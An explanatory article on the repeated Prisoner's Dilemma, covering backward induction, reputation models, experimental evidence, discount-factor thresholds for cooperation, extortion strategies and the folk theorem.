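# Defection and Extortion in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

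## What is the game, and what would it mean to be driven to defect?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each has an individual incentive to defect, but both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. Social scientists and biologists use the game as a simple model of situations in which self-interest works against a common gain, such as two firms setting prices or two hostile states deciding how much to spend on arms. Such rivals usually face the same choice repeatedly, so much of the theory concerns repeated play.

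According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in early 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and persuaded two colleagues to play it 100 times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners because he needed one for an audience of psychologists. In a common version, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each freedom in exchange for testifying against the other.

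### The payoffs

Each cell of the table gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | R, R (3, 3) | S, T (0, 5) |
| Row defects | T, S (5, 0) | P, P (1, 1) |

T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. Their conventional values are 5, 3, 1 and 0, but any values that satisfy two conditions will do.

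One condition is T > R > P > S. Defecting gives a higher payoff whether the other player cooperates (T > R) or defects (P > S), but both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection (R > P). The other condition, 2R > T + S, matters once the game repeats. Two players could take turns, one defecting while the other cooperates, and each would average (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 a round. Under this condition, that average is lower than the 3 a round each would get from steady cooperation.

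The payoffs measure everything a player cares about, not just money or years in prison. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Akin 2012) gives the example of a prisoner who goes free after sending his accomplice to prison for twenty years. If the accomplice's friends are likely to retaliate, or if the prisoner will feel guilty, his payoff for defecting on a cooperator is lower than it looked, perhaps lower than R. In that case the two were never playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, so an appeal to conscience replaces the game instead of solving it.

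### Strategies, best replies and equilibria

In a single round, a strategy is a move or a probability of making each move. In a repeated game, it is an opening move plus a rule for what to do after every possible record of past rounds.

A best reply to an opponent's strategy is a strategy that earns at least as much against it as any other would. Strategies can tie, so an opponent's strategy can have many best replies. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

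A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, gives an example in which a newcomer decides whether to enter a monopolist's market. If it stays out, it earns 0 and the monopolist earns 300. If it enters, the monopolist can share the market, for payoffs of 40 to the newcomer and 50 to the monopolist, or start a price war, for payoffs of −10 and 0. "Enter" and "share" form a Nash equilibrium. So do "stay out" and "fight any entry", because the newcomer would lose 10 by entering, and the monopolist loses nothing by making a threat it never has to carry out. But the threat isn't credible, because once the newcomer has entered, the monopolist earns 0 by fighting and 50 by sharing.

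Subgame perfection, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, removes equilibria of this sort. A pair of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they remain best replies to each other after every possible history of play, including histories they would never produce. "Stay out" and "fight" fail because fighting is not a best reply after entry. If the monopolist could bind itself in advance to fight, the threat would be credible and the newcomer would stay away. Rasmusen recommends writing any such commitment into the game as an earlier move, so that it is clear who can commit to what.

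The same issue arises in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a plan covers many histories that never occur. Against an opponent who defects in every round, a player who always defects earns exactly as much as one who plans to defect unless the opponent cooperates in round fifteen. Because that exception never applies, Nash equilibrium places no requirement on it, but subgame perfection does.

In his 1950 doctoral thesis, John Nash gave two reasons to expect players to reach an equilibrium, which Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) discuss at length in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*. In his rationalistic answer, the players are rational, know the whole game, and can work out the one correct prediction of how rational people play it. That prediction has to be an equilibrium, since otherwise a player who knew it would do something else. In his "mass-action" answer, nobody needs to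 be rational or even to know the rules. Members of large populations play the game repeatedly, notice which strategies earn higher payoffs, and move towards them, and a stable mix of strategies is then an equilibrium. Eric van Damme, one of the contributors, points out that the rationalistic argument is weak because it assumes a unique prediction, so it can't be used to determine which equilibrium players will reach when a game has several.

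### Scoring a game that never ends

If players receive a positive payoff in every round and the game never ends, their total payoffs are infinite. A player who earns 3 a round would then tie with one who earns 1, so totals can't be used to compare how well they did. Game theorists avoid this problem in two ways.

With discounting, a payoff in the next round counts for only a fraction δ of the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. A player who earns u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on has the score

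(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …).

The factor in front turns the total into a per-round figure, so that a steady 3 scores 3.

The discount factor δ can also be read as the probability that the game continues after each round, with some outside event ending it otherwise. Round two then takes place with probability δ, round three with probability δ², and the expected total payoff is the sum inside the brackets above. With δ = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, but the players can't know in advance which round will be the last, and the number of rounds has no upper limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash had noticed this equivalence by the early 1950s and pointed it out in comments on a draft of Flood's report.

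The long-run average payoff, which does not use δ, is the mean payoff per round as the number of rounds grows without limit. Early rounds don't affect it, because their share of the total number of rounds shrinks to zero. If a player earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, the long-run average is 1. The discounted score is 1.4 with δ = 0.9 and 4.2 with δ = 0.2, which gives later rounds little weight. A quick gain can therefore be worth having under heavy discounting but add nothing to the long-run average, so a claim about endless play should state which scoring method it uses.

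If a player cooperates and defects in longer and longer blocks, the running average may rise and fall forever without settling. Akin therefore proves his claims for every value to which the averages keep returning. For the simple strategies described next, the average always settles.

### How to read a memory-one strategy

A player using a memory-one strategy chooses each move based only on the previous round. That round has four possible outcomes, cc, cd, dc and dd, where c means cooperate, d means defect, and the player's own move comes first. The strategy consists of the probabilities of cooperating after each of these outcomes, (p1, p2, p3, p4), in that order. For example, p2 is the probability that the player cooperates after a round in which they cooperated and the other player defected.

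| Strategy | Rule | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect in every round | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate in every round | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect forever | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Tit for tat | Cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperate only if both players made the same move in the last round | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

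The last name fits the payoffs because the player repeats a move that earned 5 or 3 and switches after one that earned 1 or 0.

When one player records a round as cd, the other records it as dc. Suppose Ann plays win-stay, lose-shift, Bob plays tit for tat, and Bob has just defected by mistake while Ann cooperated. Ann records cd, so she uses her p2, which is 0, and defects. Bob records dc, so he uses his p3, which is 1, and cooperates. In the round after that, both defect. Then Ann cooperates again while Bob copies her defection, and the cycle repeats. Ann earns 0, 5, 1 over the cycle and Bob earns 5, 0, 1, so each has a long-run average of 2.

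The four numbers leave out the opening move. Some writers put it in front as a fifth number, as *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* does. The opening move often has no effect on the long-run average, but sometimes it changes the average a lot. In Akin's example, two players both use tit for tat, copying each other's previous move. If both open with cooperation, they each earn 3 a round forever, and if both open with defection, they each earn 1. If they open with different moves, they swap roles every round and each average 2.5.

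A zero-determinant strategy is a memory-one strategy that forces a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) described this family. An extortion strategy is a zero-determinant strategy that makes its user's surplus over P a fixed multiple, greater than one, of the other player's surplus over P. That multiple is the extortion factor, χ. With χ = 3, an opponent who averages 1.5 has a surplus of 0.5, so the extortioner has a surplus of 1.5 and averages 2.5. Young (2019), in *Reciprocal and Extortive Strategies*, uses a wider class called DaMD (defection after mutual defection), which contains every memory-one strategy with p4 = 0, including always defect, grim trigger and tit for tat. Young calls a DaMD strategy extortive when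 p2 + p3 is below 1.

### Four senses of "driven to defect"

People who say rational players must defect can be making different claims, and evidence for one claim is often not evidence for another.

(a) Defecting is best whatever the other player does. Game theorists call this dominance. A player with a dominant choice doesn't need any beliefs about the opponent. In a repeated game, "whatever the other player does" has to cover every strategy the opponent might have, including those that respond to the player's own moves, so comparing two entries in the one-round table is no longer enough to show dominance.

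(b) Every equilibrium consists of defection. In a repeated game, this means that both players defect in every round they actually play, in every equilibrium. This follows if defection is strictly best against everything, but it can also hold without dominance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a third move, "neither", to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a player who chooses "neither", cooperating earns 5 and defecting earns only 3, so defection is no longer best against everything, but mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. A claim in this sense depends on the players reaching an equilibrium, and a single cooperative equilibrium would refute it.

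(c) The opponent can choose a strategy against which no reply does better than defecting. This is closest to the everyday meaning of "driven", since one player does something to the other. Rasmusen's monopolist, once committed to fighting, drives the newcomer out of the market this way, even though the newcomer enters in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the original game. The claim concerns one opponent strategy at a time and leaves open whether the opponent has any reason to choose that strategy, or to stick to it when doing so lowers their own payoff.

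(d) Some stricter standard of rationality, or a process of learning or selection, picks defection from among several equilibria. The stag hunt, a game related to the Prisoner's Dilemma, shows how a standard can pick the equilibrium that both players like less. Two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts hares earns 3 regardless of what the other does, and one who hunts stag alone earns 0. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, expects 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hares. Two hunters who reason this way both hunt hares and earn 3 each.

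Selection can also change what counts as doing well. Akin observes that in classical game theory a player wants to maximize her own payoff and considers her opponent's payoff only to predict what the opponent will do. In evolutionary game theory, what matters is how a player does relative to the competition. A strategy that lowers its user's payoff a little and its rivals' payoffs a lot may therefore be a good choice by the evolutionary measure, even though it is a poor one by the classical measure.

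Many people had taken tit for tat's success in computer tournaments as a sign that fair and cooperative strategies do best in repeated play. Extortion strategies seemed to challenge that view because they let one player enforce an unequal split by following a fixed rule. Young went further and argued that two rational players would both adopt strategies from his wider class and so end in mutual defection, the standard theoretical outcome for a single round.

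## Why is defection the answer for one round and for any known number of rounds?

Defection is dominant in a single round. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will cooperate with probability q. She expects 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q points from defecting and 3q from cooperating, so she expects to earn 1 + q more by defecting. This margin ranges from 1 point if she is certain Bob will defect to 2 points if she is certain he will cooperate.

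As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this argument requires Ann to know only her own payoffs. She doesn't need to think Bob is rational. If Ann had the usual payoffs but Bob preferred to cooperate when she did, both would still defect, but Bob would do so only because he expected Ann to. He would have to know her payoffs and trust her to act on them. Extending the argument to repeated rounds requires similar assumptions about the other player, and most of the controversy is about them.

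Defection is no longer a dominant strategy once the game has two rounds. Against tit for tat, a player who defects twice earns 5 + 1 = 6, while one who cooperates and then defects earns 3 + 5 = 8. Against an opponent who always defects, the first plan earns 2 and the second earns 1. Neither plan is best against both opponents, so the argument for defection in a repeated game has to use equilibrium instead of dominance.

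### Two proofs for N rounds

Suppose Ann and Bob will play exactly N rounds and both know it. When they reach round N, nothing they do can affect a later round, so they face a one-round game and both defect, whatever has happened before. In round N − 1, they know that both will defect in round N regardless, so again only the current payoff matters and both defect. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, shows that the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for both players to defect after every possible history.

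A different proof shows that players also defect in every round they actually play in any Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker requirement than subgame perfection.

If someone cooperates with positive probability under a pair of strategies, there is a last round, k, in which either player does so. Suppose Ann cooperates in round k after some history that play can reach. Both players are certain to defect from round k + 1 onwards, so she earns 1 in each remaining round. If she instead defects in round k and every round after it, she gains at least 1 point in round k. Her later payoffs can't fall, because defecting earns at least 1 in each round whatever Bob does. She does better by changing only her own strategy, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

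Bob can't deter defection with threats here, because the worst he can do to a defector is defect, and he was going to do that anyway. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the result also holds for correlated equilibria, in which the players can base their moves on signals from an outside source. The players never cooperate in equilibrium play, but *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) notes that a Nash equilibrium may include some cooperation after histories that never occur, whereas a subgame-perfect equilibrium may not.

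Nash's rationalistic argument requires a unique prediction. When the last round is known, every equilibrium leads to defection in every round, so the argument is stronger here than in most repeated games.

### What the players must know about the ending

Few real relationships have a known number of rounds. In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka observed that the induction still works if the players know only an upper bound on the number of rounds, provided the bound is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Carroll later stated the argument more mathematically. If the bound is b, the players would defect in round b if they reached it, and they can reason backwards from there as before.

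Upper bounds on the number of rounds are easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a shopkeeper, Jones, who can't make more than one sale a second and won't live a thousand years. He and his customer Smith can therefore be sure that they will do business fewer than a trillion times. According to Kavka's argument, that bound gives each of them enough reason to cheat the other today.

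The encyclopedia replies that the example doesn't fit the standard model of a game with an uncertain end. That model assumes that the players know from the start how likely the game is to continue after each round. If one of those probabilities is zero, they also know the last possible round. Smith and Jones would have to know today that their final transaction could take place no later than, say, noon on a particular day in 2030. The example is plausible because they know some upper bound on the number of rounds but not the lowest one, and the standard model doesn't allow for that ignorance.

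Becker and Cudd noticed that the induction can start even without a bound on the number of rounds, provided that the chance of continuing becomes and stays small enough. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting now gains at least 1 point. A player who keeps defecting earns at least 1 in each later round, and nobody can earn more than 5, so cooperating now can improve the future by at most 4 points a round. If the chance of another round never again exceeds p, the expected number of future rounds is at most p/(1 − p). Cooperating now can therefore add at most 4p/(1 − p) points in later rounds, which is less than the 1 point gained by defecting if p is below one fifth. Once the chance of continuing has permanently dropped below that level, both players defect whatever they expect of each other, and the induction works backward from that round.

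This version requires the players to know a lot. Each must work out the round at which the future stops mattering, believe that the other has worked it out too, and believe that the other expects this. No such round exists when the chance of continuing is constant and fairly high.

The result also depends on common knowledge of the number of rounds. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from this common knowledge is enough to permit cooperation. Nash equilibria of finitely repeated games can then come close to any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone.

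### What should a player believe after a surprise?

Backward induction relies on predictions about situations that rational players would never reach if its conclusion is correct. Suppose Ann and Bob have cooperated for the first fifty of a hundred rounds. The argument requires Ann to predict that Bob will defect in round 51 because he is rational, even though he has passed up fifty chances to defect. Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden raised this objection in 1989. Players who begin fully confident in each other's rationality may lose that confidence when one of them cooperates, so neither can be sure at the outset that the other would respond to cooperation by defecting.

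Cristina Bicchieri and Brian Skyrms developed the stronger objection that the assumptions are self-defeating. Ann can make a rational Bob doubt her rationality by behaving irrationally. If she could work out that cooperating a few times early on would lead him to cooperate for most of the game, the standard assumptions would imply both that she should always defect and that she would do better if she didn't.

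Much of the debate concerns a simpler game, the centipede. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version by Sobel in which two players take turns removing one or two dollar bills from a stack. The game ends when someone takes two or the stack runs out, and each player keeps what they have taken. By backward induction, the first player should take two dollars on the first turn, even if this leaves 98 in the stack.

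In 1995, Robert Aumann defended that conclusion by proving that common knowledge of rationality implies the backward-induction outcome in games where the players move one at a time and see every earlier move. Ken Binmore objected that a rational player stays on the predicted path because of what would happen if she left it, but if she did leave it, her opponent might reasonably stop thinking of her as rational. Aumann's theorem assumes rational choices even at points the players never reach. Aumann regarded common knowledge of rationality as an ideal condition that people rarely meet, and accepted that taking the money at once can be irrational when that condition fails.

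The critics have a good case against the claim that rationality alone compels defection in every round, but they haven't produced a cooperative equilibrium. The proof for Nash equilibrium doesn't depend on what players would believe after an unexpected move, so this dispute doesn't affect it. If two players cooperate in a game of known length, with the standard payoffs and no doubts about each other, at least one of them is not making a best reply, either because they misjudged the other player or because they passed up a gain.

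### A small doubt about the other player

Kreps and colleagues change what the players know. In their main model, Bob doesn't know whether Ann is rational. There is a small probability q that she can play only tit for tat.

A rough calculation shows why a small q can matter. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and Bob thinks that Ann either plays tit for tat or always defects. Against tit for tat, he scores 302 if he cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the last, but only 104 if he always defects. Against constant defection, he loses 1 point by trying cooperation once. The attempt is worthwhile if 198q is greater than 1 − q, which means any q above 1/199, or about half a percent.

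Rational Ann won't simply defect, however, because she has a reputation to protect. If she does something a tit-for-tat player would never do, Bob learns that she is rational, the usual induction applies, and both defect to the end. Defecting on a cooperative Bob therefore earns her at most 4 points more than mutual defection, all in that round. If she keeps imitating tit-for-tat, Bob may cooperate in all the later rounds, and that chance is worth more when more rounds remain.

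Kreps and colleagues derive a bound from this comparison. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, rational Ann is certain to cooperate when more than 2 + 6/q rounds remain, provided Bob did not defect in the previous round. This threshold is 62 rounds if q is one in ten and 602 if it is one in a hundred. The number of rounds in which either player defects also has a limit that depends on q but not on N, so in a very long game the players cooperate almost throughout. Both bounds hold in every sequential equilibrium, a version of subgame perfection for games in which players are unsure about each other. Cooperation can last much longer than these bounds guarantee.

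Bob doesn't need to have the doubt himself. Suppose he knows that Ann is rational, but she isn't sure that he knows. She plays tit for tat, hoping to deceive him, and he acts as if she has succeeded because that benefits him too. Kreps and colleagues show that the same pattern can arise from doubts at higher levels.

But the outcome depends on what the players suspect about each other. If Bob suspects only that Ann might enjoy mutual cooperation too much to want to exploit him, and his own ordinary payoffs are common knowledge, both players defect throughout. If each has this suspicion about the other, cooperation until near the end becomes an equilibrium, but there are also equilibria without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fudenberg and Maskin showed that suitable doubts can support any level of cooperation. The model therefore explains how rational players could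 cooperate in a finite game, but predicting how much they will cooperate requires specifying what they suspect.

### Settling for almost the best

The economist Roy Radner instead assumed that the players are fully informed but will accept a strategy that earns slightly less than the best one available. In an approximate equilibrium, or epsilon-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by changing strategy.

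Take N = 100 and let both players use grim trigger, which can be an exact equilibrium when there is no last round. Each earns 300. A player who first defects in round k and continues to defect earns

3(k − 1) + 5 + (100 − k).

The total is 302 for k = 100, 300 for k = 99 and 298 for k = 98, and it keeps falling for earlier defections. The best deviation gains 2 points in total, or 0.02 a round. The average gain shrinks as the game gets longer, so for any positive epsilon per round, the pair is an approximate equilibrium if the game is long enough.

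This result depends heavily on averaging the gain over all the rounds. By round 100 the other 99 rounds are over, and the player chooses between 3 points and 5. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, study a stricter standard that measures the possible gain at the moment of deviation. If players ignore only gains of less than 1 point at that moment, they still defect in round 100, and backward induction removes cooperation from every earlier round.

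Limits on memory or computing power can have a similar effect to a tolerance for small losses. A player who can't keep track of a long game may be unable to carry out a plan to cooperate until just before the end. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that frequent cooperation can be an equilibrium among players with such limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that all these approaches also allow equilibria with very little cooperation, and calls it unfortunate that they attribute cooperation to a lack of knowledge or ability.

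### What people do when they know the last round

People usually cooperate for part of a game of known length, but for decades experiments gave conflicting results on whether experience makes them defect sooner. In 1986 Selten and Stoecker found that players planned their first defection for earlier rounds as they gained experience, but in 1993 Andreoni and Miller found that the first defection came later with experience.

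*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyses data from five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and reports a new one with 212 students at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 games, each with a new randomly chosen partner. Every game had either four or eight rounds, and the students knew which. Mutual cooperation always paid 51 and mutual defection 39. Under the "difficult" payoffs, defecting on a cooperator paid 87 and left the cooperator with 5. Under the "easy" payoffs, the figures were 63 and 22.

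Embrey and colleagues measured how risky it is to start by cooperating. They assumed that the other player uses either grim trigger or always defect, and calculated how likely grim trigger must be for a player to do equally well with either strategy. A high figure means that cooperation requires a lot of trust. The table gives this figure and the percentage of students who cooperated.

| Payoffs and length | Trust needed | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 16–30 |
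|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 1.00 | 29.1% | 19.5% | 3.2% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 0.41 | 49.3% | 57.1% | 4.0% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 49.0% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 79.7% | 88.2% | 3.0% |

In the two middle rows, the four-round and eight-round games required the same trust, and students' first-round cooperation rates did not differ significantly. If people cooperated in long games mainly because they can't reason back through many rounds, which is a common explanation, students should have cooperated more in the eight-round game. A longer game seems to encourage cooperation mostly because players have more to gain from cooperating.

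The data also explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Beginners often switched back and forth between cooperation and defection. With practice, most came to use what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates until a planned round, or until the other player defects, and then defects for good. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. Learning to play this way increased cooperation in the opening rounds. But the best reply to someone who plans to defect from round six is to defect from round five, and players gradually moved their planned defections earlier. Among pairs who got past the first round, the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved about one round earlier for every ten games.

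This resembles backward induction by trial and error, and it can be very slow. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated up to 1,000 games. Cooperation soon fell below 10% in three of the four conditions. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80% even after many games, though it was still declining. The students' strategies in that game were often not the best available, but they earned only slightly less than the best ones, much as Radner's account would suggest.

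Players don't necessarily keep defecting earlier as they gain experience. In an experiment by Mao and colleagues, published in 2017, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection initially moved earlier, but partial cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40% of the players never defected first, even when this cost them a substantial amount.

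Evidence for the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues is mixed. Andreoni and Miller told some subjects that they had a 50% chance of facing a computer that played tit for tat, and these subjects cooperated more, as the model predicts. But when Cox and colleagues (2015) showed first movers how their partners had behaved in an earlier experiment, cooperation rose, even though revealing a partner's type should have removed the uncertainty that reputation depends on.

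A later experiment, *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2021), measured what players expect of each other. About 300 subjects played with the easy payoffs, some in games of exactly eight rounds and others in games that continued after each round with probability 7/8. After four games, the experimenters began asking subjects in every round how likely the other player was to cooperate, and paid them for accuracy.

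In both kinds of game, more than 80% of experienced subjects cooperated in the first round. Those who knew which round was last expected cooperation to break down near the end, but they underestimated how sharply. After six rounds of mutual cooperation, they overestimated the chance of cooperation in round seven by 13 percentage points. Aoyagi and colleagues calculate that about 80% of these subjects would have cooperated too much if they had made the best reply to their own beliefs. Slight optimism can therefore keep people cooperating even if they are not altruistic and do think ahead to the last round.

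The subjects' expectations also depended on whether they knew the game was about to end. After seven rounds of unbroken cooperation, subjects who knew that round eight was the last put the chance of further cooperation below 60%, while those whose game might continue put it above 95%.

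## What changes when there is no last round?

John Nash pointed out the difference between a known and an unknown last round soon after Flood and Dresher ran their 1950 experiment, in which two colleagues played the game 100 times for pennies. The payoffs were not symmetric. Constant mutual defection would have earned one player nothing and the other 50 cents, while constant mutual cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar, respectively. Roth (1993) reports in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* that they earned 40 and 65 cents. Flood and Dresher took this as evidence that people don't generally play equilibrium strategies.

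Nash disagreed, in comments later printed in *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958). He argued that the players had played one large game rather than 100 separate ones, and that a strategy in this game is a complete plan that includes reactions to the other player's moves. Constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium. But Nash described another pair of plans, now called grim trigger, in which each player cooperates until the other defects and then always defects. He called this pair "very nearly at equilibrium" with 100 rounds, and said it becomes an exact equilibrium if the stopping point is indeterminate, or if the game is infinite and payoffs carry interest.

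Nash thought 100 rounds were too many for anyone to reason backward from the last one. He expected people to play roughly as they would with no known end, apart from some aggression in the last rounds and perhaps a few earlier attempts to test the opponent. He was surprised by how often the two players failed to cooperate. "One would have thought them more rational," he wrote. Flood and Dresher published his comments but kept their own interpretation.

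### Why backward induction can't start

Backward induction starts from a round in which nothing the players do can affect later play. If the chance of continuing is always δ, there is no such round, and the game ahead always looks the same as it did at the start. With δ = 0.9, for example, a player expects nine more rounds after the current one, whether it is round 1 or round 500.

The other proof for a game of known length starts from the last round in which anyone might cooperate. Two players who cooperate forever have no such round, so the proof doesn't apply to them. It still rules out any equilibrium in which cooperation is certain to end by a fixed round, such as round 1,000, because whoever was due to cooperate last would gain by defecting instead.

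Uncertainty about the end matters more than the length of the game. A game with δ = 1/2 has a cooperative equilibrium even though it lasts only two rounds on average, while a game that players know will last exactly a million rounds has none.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that people have used δ to explain some everyday behaviour. Villagers may be more courteous than city dwellers, and customers may tip better in local restaurants, because they are more likely to meet the same people again.

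### Constant defection and constant cooperation are both equilibria

Suppose Bob always defects. Nothing Ann does will change his later moves, so in every round she chooses between 1 point for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Her best reply is to defect every time. This is true after any history, even fifty rounds of mutual cooperation, because Bob's strategy is to defect from then on. The same reasoning applies to Bob if Ann always defects. The pair of always-defect strategies is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium at every discount factor. It is also one when players care about their long-run average payoff, although Ann then has other best replies, since cooperating a few times doesn't change her average.

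Suppose both players use grim trigger in its memory-one form, (1, 0, 0, 0). Each cooperates in the first round and after any round in which both cooperated, and defects otherwise. There are two kinds of history to check.

If either player defected in the last round, Bob will defect now. Because he defects now, he will also defect in the next round and in every later one, whatever Ann does. Her best reply is to defect, as it was against a player who always defects.

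If the last round was mutual cooperation, or the game has just begun, Ann scores 3 by continuing to cooperate. If she defects, she gets 5 once and at most 1 in each later round, for a score of 5(1 − δ) + δ. She has no reason to defect if

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

Defecting gains Ann 2 points now and loses her 2 points in every later round, so she gains nothing overall if she expects at least one more round on average. For other payoffs, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). In Flood and Dresher's game, the formula gives 1/2 for one player and 2/3 for the other, so Nash's pair of plans is an equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3.

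No other threat can sustain constant cooperation below δ = 1/2, because permanent defection is the harshest punishment available to Bob. Whatever he does, Ann can get at least 1 a round by defecting.

### Less patient players can take turns

Players with δ below 1/2 can still cooperate some of the time. Suppose Ann cooperates in odd rounds while Bob defects, and they swap roles in even rounds. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever. The player whose turn it is to cooperate expects payoffs of 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, for a score of 5δ/(1 + δ). Defecting instead would yield 1 in this round and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

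5δ/(1 + δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/4.

The other player already earns 5 this round and has nothing to gain by breaking the pattern. In general, turn-taking can be sustained when δ ≥ (P − S)/(T − P). This threshold is lower than the one for constant cooperation because a player who breaks the pattern gains only 1 point, by getting the mutual defection payoff instead of being exploited, while a player who breaks off constant cooperation gains 2.

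When δ is below 1/4, no cooperation is possible in equilibrium. Suppose Ann is supposed to cooperate in some round. If Bob is cooperating too, she gives up 2 points by not defecting, and her score from the next round onwards, w, would have to be more than 7 to make up for it. That is impossible because no round pays more than 5. The players therefore never cooperate in the same round, so their payoffs in any round add up to at most 5. If Bob is defecting, Ann gets 0 now and needs δw ≥ 1, which means w must be more than 4. But Bob can secure 1 a round for himself, which leaves at most 4 for Ann. The conclusion also holds if the players choose their moves at random.

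Equilibrium payoffs can change abruptly at such a threshold. Sorin (1986), in *On Repeated Games with Complete Information*, studied a game in which mutual cooperation pays 4, mutual defection pays 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Grim trigger and turn-taking then both require a discount factor of at least 1/4. Sorin proved that mutual defection gives the only equilibrium payoff below 1/4, and that a two-dimensional region of equilibrium payoffs appears at exactly 1/4.

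Dale Stahl charted in 1991 how the equilibrium payoffs of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma vary with the discount factor. In *The Maximum Efficient Equilibrium Payoff in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2000), Mailath, Obara and Sekiguchi examined the efficient ones, where neither player could get more without the other getting less. They found that when the discount factor is above a critical value, every efficient pair of payoffs that gives each player at least P can be reached in equilibrium. The critical value is 3/4 for the payoffs they used, and the same method gives 5/7 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

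| Discount factor | What equilibrium allows with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Only mutual defection |
| From 1/4 to just below 1/2 | Some cooperation, such as taking turns, but not constant mutual cooperation |
| From 1/2 | Constant mutual cooperation |
| From 5/7 | Every efficient pair of payoffs that gives each player at least 1 |

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in every row.

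When δ is between 1/2 and 5/7, the highest score a player can get in an efficient equilibrium sometimes falls as δ rises. At δ = 0.5, Ann does best if she defects on Bob once and they then cooperate forever, which gives her a score of 4. At δ = 0.55, the same plan gives her only 3.9, because her early gain counts for less. Bob could now tolerate a slightly worse deal, but Ann can exploit him only for a whole number of rounds, and a second round would leave him with less than he could get by defecting. Once δ reaches about 0.58, she can exploit him for two rounds, and her score jumps to about 4.33. Mailath and colleagues proved that irregularities of this kind occur in any Prisoner's Dilemma.

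### The folk theorem

Constant cooperation, constant defection and turn-taking are three of infinitely many equilibria. The folk theorem describes the payoffs that equilibria can produce when players are patient. It got its name because game theorists in the 1950s knew the basic result but nobody had published it.

A pair of payoffs is feasible if it is a weighted average of the four cells of the payoff table. The players can reach it by visiting the cells in proportion to those weights. A player's minimax value is the highest payoff the player can guarantee whatever the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is P, because the worst an opponent can do is defect and the best reply is to defect as well.

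*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a two-player version of the theorem that applies to this game. For any feasible pair of payoffs (v₁, v₂) with v₁ > P and v₂ > P, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the players score exactly v₁ and v₂, provided the discount factor δ is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on the pair. The theorem assumes that the players can base their moves on a random event they both observe, such as a coin toss. Without one, they can come as close to these payoffs as they like by rotating among the cells of the payoff matrix.

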